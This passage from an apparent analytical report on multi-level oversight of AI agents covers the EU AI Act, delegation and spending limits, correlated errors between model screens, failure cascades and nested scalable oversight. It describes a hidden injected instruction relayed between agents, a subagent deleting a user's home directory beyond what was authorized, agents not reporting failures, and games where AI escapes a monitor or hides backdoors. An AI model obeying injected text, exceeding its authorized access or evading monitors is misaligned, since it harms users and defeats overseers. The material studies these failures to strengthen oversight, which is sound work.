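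Gardhouse and colleagues also describe how companies gain great influence over the rules meant to restrain them when regulators depend on the industry's knowledge. Most members of the committee that writes the technical standards for the AI Act come from industry, and few academics or civil society groups take part, often because they lack the money. It seems better to leave the expertise inside companies but have outsiders set the minimum standard and check a sample of the work, which needs fewer people than doing all the oversight from outside.

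### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classifies as high-risk (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of July 27, 2026). Providers, the companies that put a system on the market or into service, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and stop it "in a safe state".

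The article doesn't require anyone to approve each action. Oversight has to fit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a provider could meet the requirement with good monitoring and a stop button. However, for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless this would be disproportionate under EU or national law for purposes such as policing or border control.

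None of this applies yet. The original date was August 2, 2026, which Telukunta and colleagues still give in their paper of that month, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed it. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from the Council of the EU, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products.

Article 14 works mainly at the deployment level. It governs how a provider designs a system so that people can intervene in particular actions, and it doesn't cover a company's board, bonuses or reporting lines. Gardhouse and colleagues also find a gap between the provider and the organization that uses the system. The provider must build in oversight measures or specify them for the user. The user must assign competent people, follow the instructions and monitor the system, but the Act doesn't clearly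 require it to implement complex oversight measures. They add that the article assumes people can follow an agent's behavior in real time and halt it safely, which may not be possible.

Some US states regulate AI at the level of the organization. Gardhouse and colleagues point to laws in California and New York that impose heavier duties based on the developer's characteristics rather than on a particular system. California requires covered developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to send summaries of their assessments of internally used models to the state. These laws apply only to large developers, so they can miss dangerous agents at smaller companies.

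The invented company develops no frontier models, so the state laws wouldn't cover it. Its payments agents probably don't count as high-risk under the AI Act. An agent that screened job applicants probably would, because the high-risk list includes employment. The company would then need competent people to oversee that deployment, but AI oversight law would still let it decide how to check its other agents and its own management.

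## Connecting the levels and avoiding shared failures

Authority and limits have to pass down from the organization to its deployments and their actions, and summaries and alarms have to pass back up. The invented company's board can decide that agents may not pay a new supplier without a person's approval, but the decision has no effect until the software that sends payments enforces it. The payment gate may also refuse the same odd invoice 40 times in a week, and the people who approve releases won't know unless someone tells them.

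Much of the 2026 research on such channels is about chains of agents that hand work to other agents. These chains are usually within one deployment, so they are only a small model of a company. But researchers can run them thousands of times and read every message.

### Passing authority down

In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) describe a chain of delegation that starts with Alice, a developer who has the right to read a project's design documents and change its code. Alice delegates these rights to a planning agent for a limited time. The planner then gives the right to read the documents to one agent, DocReader, and the right to change the code to another, Copilot.

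When DocReader requests a document, software outside the agents checks that the chain of delegation starts with someone who may read the document, that every delegation from that person to DocReader is currently valid, and that DocReader is working in the part of the organization that the document belongs to. Ibrahim and Li prove that under their scheme no agent gets access unless all three conditions hold. When Alice's delegation expires, every agent below her in the chain loses the access that depended on it. The median check took less than seven milliseconds in their tests, so it could be run even before a payment that becomes final in 20 seconds.

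Suppose the document contains a hidden instruction to push the code to production. DocReader can't obey, because it may only read, but it could pass the instruction to the planner as advice. The planner could then ask Copilot, which is allowed to change code, to carry it out. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only what each agent may access and ignores the messages between them.

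According to Tallam, existing policy engines typically check only the last agent in the chain, so they don't enforce limits set earlier. If a manager sets a €10,000 limit but the last agent's own account allows payments of up to €50,000, the software will allow a €50,000 payment.

*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that delegation can't increase authority under certain conditions, and these conditions show where else limits get lost. Each credential has to state the exact limit, not just a category. For example, a credential marked "payments" omits the limit "to approved suppliers, up to €5,000". The checkpoint has to be able to evaluate that limit, and agents that share an allowance have to reserve their parts of it so that two of them can't spend the same money.

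*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) reports that one existing protocol passes a spending ceiling down the delegation chain but keeps no running balance. If a manager allows €20,000 and the planner passes that ceiling to five agents, each can stay within it while together they spend €100,000. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a design in which the infrastructure tracks total spending, the number of irreversible effects and the length of the chain, so no agent can adjust these figures.

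### Limits that get lost in retelling

Many limits begin as a sentence from a person, and agents restate sentences. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MasDrift*, measured what happens to such limits in 600 office tasks. In one, the user asks for a check of pending supplier payments and a draft batch, and adds that nothing may go out before the user approves. The agents have tools for drafting and, beside them, the tool that pays. Nobody attacks the system. These are the averages for five models:

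| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks with a forbidden action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 85% | 0.4% |
| Agents working as equals | 86% | 0.7% |
| One level of supervising agents | 94% | 2.7% |
| Two levels | 98% | 11.7% |
| Three levels | 99% | 19.8% |

In over 70% of the cases where the limit was lost, it was lost at the first handoff, when the agent in charge described the job to the next one. Adding levels put more agents with powerful tools after that handoff, where they acted without the limit, but it didn't make the limit disappear more often.

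Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, a separate agent turns the user's original request into a rule for each tool, and software checks every call against those rules, regardless of what the agents have told each other. This reduced forbidden actions with every model and blocked at most 3.5% of required calls. In the other, each agent passes the rules on and may narrow but not widen them. This eliminated forbidden actions but blocked up to 54.5% of required calls, because an agent that delegates can't foresee what the delegated work will need and narrows the rules too far.

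This is a good reason for the company to keep limits in one store that the payment gate reads directly, instead of relying on each level to pass them on. The evidence comes from simulated tasks, and the deeper hierarchies also had more handoffs and tool calls, so depth alone may not explain the rise. It is also only indirect evidence about people. A manager who hears "no agent may pay a new supplier without approval" and tells the engineers to "be careful with new suppliers" makes the same mistake, but *MasDrift* can't show how often managers do that.

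This failure has also happened outside experiments. Xu and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which a user asked OpenAI's Codex to clean up one project folder, and a subordinate agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent that had access to the whole file system, although the user's request had not authorized that access.

### Warnings that don't arrive

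*Lost in Delegation* (2026) studies AI search systems in which one agent directs another that reads web pages. In one case, the reading agent couldn't look up GDP growth on the World Bank's website because the site blocks automated readers. It didn't report the failure, so the directing agent kept asking for the same thing. Instructing the reading agents to report such failures helped only a little.

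A report can also arrive but have no effect. In another case, a subordinate agent correctly reported that a novel was published in 2016, but the directing agent's own reasoning gave 2022, so it concluded that the subordinate was wrong. A manager who is sure that a supplier is genuine might dismiss a reviewer's warning in the same way, which is why Beer's algedonic channel can bypass the immediate superior.

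*Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) goes further and lets alarms change permissions automatically. If an attacker takes over the first agent in a chain after it has delegated work, the agents below it still hold valid credentials, and a check of only the requesting agent would let them continue. In this design, an accepted alarm about one agent can restrict work above and below it in the chain. So if the agent that reads invoices finds hidden instructions in one, the planner could no longer pay that invoice but could continue its other work.

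If a required signal is missing or out of date, the design refuses the request. The paper presents a model and worked examples but no experiment. The design also relies on other software to detect problems, so it adds no restrictions when that software fails to raise an alarm.

Even an accurate summary can hide a problem. When Xu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for every agent, the user's limit got lost in 44.7% of multi-agent runs, but agents took a forbidden action in fewer than 1%. A release board that received only the second figure would have seen almost no sign of trouble. When Xu and colleagues then kept Sol in charge but gave the work to a cheaper model, GPT-5.4 Nano, forbidden actions in the hierarchies rose from 1.0% of tasks to 24.9%.

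The company should therefore report both harms and near misses upward. *FRACTAL*'s upward channel would drop most near misses, since it carries only concerns above a threshold. The company should also treat a cheaper model at the bottom of a chain as a new release, even if it and the model in charge have each passed their own tests.

### What a common record gains

The levels can keep records in the same format even if they make decisions differently. In the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), an agent that declines a task must give a reason from a list, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or a limit on its authority. The system records the refusal and passes the case to a suitable person.

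Suppose the company's agents decline 500 tasks in a month, and 400 of the refusals are recorded as due to a limit on authority. The payments manager can see that the limits are stopping ordinary work, and the release board can consider raising them in the next version. If refusals were worded differently in each deployment, someone would have to read all 500 to find this out. Estimating how far errors spread between agents also requires records that link a bad payment to the false note that caused it.

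A common format also helps whoever receives a case. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what an escalation should contain, including the original goal word for word, the condition that triggered it, the evidence, and a suggested next step clearly marked as such. The exact wording matters because limits tend to disappear when an agent restates the goal. Tallam similarly wants the network, identity, device and data systems to add what they did to one shared record per decision, instead of keeping four separate logs. If the quarterly review keeps the same identifiers, an auditor who doubts a total can trace it to the individual payments.

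However, if a shared format has no field for a piece of information, such as whether a payment relied on another agent's note, that information can go missing at every level at once.

### The same blind spot twice

The same thing happens when two levels share a check. In the earlier example, a screen that catches 90% of harmful actions misses 10 of the 100 that occur each day. If the company adds a second screen that also catches 90% and makes its errors independently, only one harmful action gets past both. If the second screen is a copy of the first, it misses the same 10, so the company pays for a second screen that adds no protection.

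Real pairs of screens fall between these cases. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. If each screen misses a share *p* of harmful actions, both miss a share *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). Dividing by *p* gives the share of the first screen's misses that the second also misses, which is *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.1, the second screen misses on average 1 + 9*ρ* of the 10 harmful actions that the first misses.

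Two studies from 2026 give an idea of how large *ρ* is for language models that judge text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with those of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better. They found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built on small open-weight models (models that anyone can download), and 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. If pairs of screens had the same correlations, the results would be:

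| Second screen | *ρ* | Harmful actions past both, out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0 | 1.0 |
| As in the ten open-weight judges | 0.21 | 2.9 |
| As in Kohli's nine judges | 0.39 | 4.5 |
| As in the three leading models | 0.56 | 6.0 |
| Identical | 1 | 10.0 |

The three leading models come from three different companies, so buying the second screen from another supplier doesn't make it independent. They were also the most accurate judges, right in 91–93% of cases. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product data, found some benefit from variety: the correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. But its 21 judges together provided only as much independent information as 2.6 votes.

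These correlations come from judging text, and they combine all kinds of error. They could be higher or lower for a screen that looks for harmful payments.

A less accurate second screen can catch more of the harmful actions that the first one misses if its errors are less correlated with the first's. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim's study, the leading models' errors had a correlation of 0.07 with those of the open-weight models, which were wrong about a third of the time. If the first screen misses 10 of every 100 harmful actions, a second screen that misses 34% and has that correlation with the first would let about 4.4 of those 10 through. A second screen that misses only 10% but has a correlation of 0.56 would let six through. However, the less accurate screen would probably raise more false alarms, which someone would have to review.

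Changing the kind of software may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two products built specifically to make decisions, and found that they mostly made mistakes on the same cases. A check that uses different evidence seems more promising. Two models that read the same forged invoice may both accept it as real, while checking the invoice against the bank account on file uses information the forger may not control.

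To find a shared blind spot, the company needs cases whose right answer it already knows, such as the planted errors it uses to test its reviewers. It can't find one by counting disagreements. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that models that consistently make the same error don't contradict each other.

People's errors aren't necessarily independent of software's. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check missed. If their errors had been independent, they would have caught about 16.

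Shared errors do the most damage when the higher level is supposed to find the lower level's failures. If the same model screens payments, tests releases and reads the logs for the quarterly review, a kind of fraud it can't recognize will pass all three checks. But an audit tool that finds only four of every ten actions the gate missed can still reveal a weakness in the gate, unless the six it misses are all of one kind.

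### Failures that cause more failures

Failures can also spread from agent to agent, so Telukunta and colleagues include a term for each interacting pair in their formula for a group's risk. If each of the company's 19,900 pairs added a fiftieth of the risk that one agent poses alone, the pairs would add about twice as much risk as the 200 agents' individual risks combined. Most pairs probably never interact, so the company would need a map of which agents read each other's work before it could estimate this total.

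Telukunta and colleagues use *k* for the average number of further failures that each failure causes. One failure leads to *k* more, those lead to *k*², and so on, so the expected total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*) if *k* is below 1. The expected total, including the first failure, is 5 at *k* = 0.8 and 10 at *k* = 0.9. At 1 or more, it has no limit, and in practice the failures keep spreading until no agents are left to fail or someone stops the spread.

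So even a modest check between agents can prevent many failures. If it stops a quarter of the spread, *k* falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and the total falls from 5 to 2.5. But a record without widespread failures doesn't prove that *k* is low. Even if *k* is 1.5, about 42% of initial failures die out on their own, assuming further failures occur at random (following a Poisson distribution).

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) relates the spread of errors to how a team of agents is connected. Let *β* be the chance per step that an agent adopts an error from another agent whose work it reads, and *δ* the chance per step that a mistaken agent gets corrected. If every agent reads the work of *d* others, errors grow at first when *βd* > *δ*. With *β* at 2% and *δ* at 10%, an error dies out if each agent reads four others. If each reads ten, the number of mistaken agents initially grows by about 10% per step.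 If all 200 agents read everything the others write in one shared file, the number grows almost fivefold in the first step.

Using the same model for every agent probably makes this worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists it as a risk factor, because agents with the same blind spots are less able to correct a wrong input from another agent.

Tests of single agents seem able to reveal some of these risks, although Telukunta and colleagues argue that they can't. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) measures how each agent responds to errors in what it receives, and uses those measurements to predict how errors spread through the whole system. The predictions captured relative differences in how strongly errors spread. A release test could therefore give each agent false notes and count how often it passes them on, as well as how many errors it makes by itself.

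### The evidence behind CASE

Telukunta and colleagues ran three studies to support their framework, CASE. For the first, they collected 62 incidents involving agents: 35 from the AI Incident Database, 26 from accounts by vendors and researchers, and one from an MIT repository. They sorted the incidents by CASE's four layers: single agents, groups of agents, human supervision and fleet operations. More than one layer contributed to 51 of the incidents (82%, 95% interval 71% to 90%).

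Claude Opus 4.8 coded all the candidate cases twice, from differently worded prompts. GPT-5.6-terra then coded them again, and the first author settled the disagreements. The two models agreed fairly well on which cases to include and which layer was the main one, with a kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the 82% depends on the additional layers, and the models' answers on those overlapped by only 17% on average. Failures involving several layers are probably common, but the exact share is very uncertain.

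The second study examined the public documentation of 22 tools for running agents. None fully covered interactions between agents, and three covered them partly. The third study scored 35 deployments using published case studies, engineering blogs, talks and job advertisements. All 35 fell in the lowest of five maturity bands.

The scoring rule made that last result almost inevitable. A deployment's score is 0.6 times its weakest layer plus 0.4 times the average of all four, and anything without public evidence counts as absent. All 35 deployments scored zero for interactions between agents. To reach the second band, which starts at 0.25, each would have needed to average 0.83 out of 1 on the other three layers, and 28 of them scored 0.25 on each. The study mainly shows that companies don't publish evidence of managing interactions between their agents. Telukunta and colleagues accept that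 the second and third results may both arise because few companies run large groups of agents yet, so there is little demand for such tools.

They also have a stake in the outcome. They operate agent platforms for large companies, they wrote the list of controls they used to score the tools and deployments, and a gap that nobody has filled helps them promote their framework. In their favor, they published their code and data and reported that two of their predictions failed. They had expected groups of agents or human supervision to be the main layer in a substantial share of incidents, but the figure was 15%. They had also expected human supervision to be the weakest layer in most deployments, but the weakest was interactions between agents.

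Even a reliable 82% would show only how often failures cross CASE's layers, not how often they cross from actions to deployments or organizations.

### When each overseer checks a stronger one

In nested scalable oversight, a trusted AI model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and oversees an even stronger one. This comes closer than most AI research to repeating a single oversight step at every level. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well nested oversight would work by having models play four games against each other.

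They rated the models' general ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead normally wins about 91% of the time. The table gives their estimates of how often oversight succeeds if the strongest model is 400 points above the first overseer and the number of steps is the best possible:

| Game | What the overseer does | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify the one hidden enemy among them | 13.5% |
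| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector looks for a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses is right in half of all debates, so 51.7% is barely better than chance.

More steps make each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. If the overseer's rating in a game is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, the overseer wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)). Suppose the total gap in general ability is 800 points, and each point of general ability adds one point to either role. The result depends on which role is easier for models of equal ability:

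| Steps | Overseer has a 600-point advantage at equal ability | No advantage at equal ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 58% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 68% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 65% | 0.03% |

Repeating the step helps a lot in the middle column, up to a point, but in the right-hand column it only adds chances to fail. In the real games Mafia, Debate and Wargames, more steps helped as the gap grew. In these three games, the overseer's skill rises faster with general ability than its opponent's does. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for a middle range of gaps and one step was best for larger gaps.

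Engels and colleagues ran only single oversight steps and calculated the results for multiple steps, and they told the models to be deceptive instead of training them to be. They warn that steps may depend on one another in practice, which could compound or reduce errors. Their results support the claim that repeating one kind of oversight step helps if overseeing is easier than evading at equal ability, or becomes so as models improve.

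The company's levels don't form this kind of chain. A release isn't a more capable version of a payment, and the people who approve it don't become trustworthy because the payment gate approved them. Nested oversight also fails if any step fails, while checks at different levels can sometimes back each other up. If three independent steps each work 90% of the time, all three succeed only 73% of the time, but three independent checks that each have a 90% chance of stopping the same harm would all miss it only once in 1,000 times. However, few of the company's harms go through all three checks while they can still be stopped. A bonus scheme that rewards speed never goes through the payment gate, and a fraudulent payment is final long before the quarterly review.
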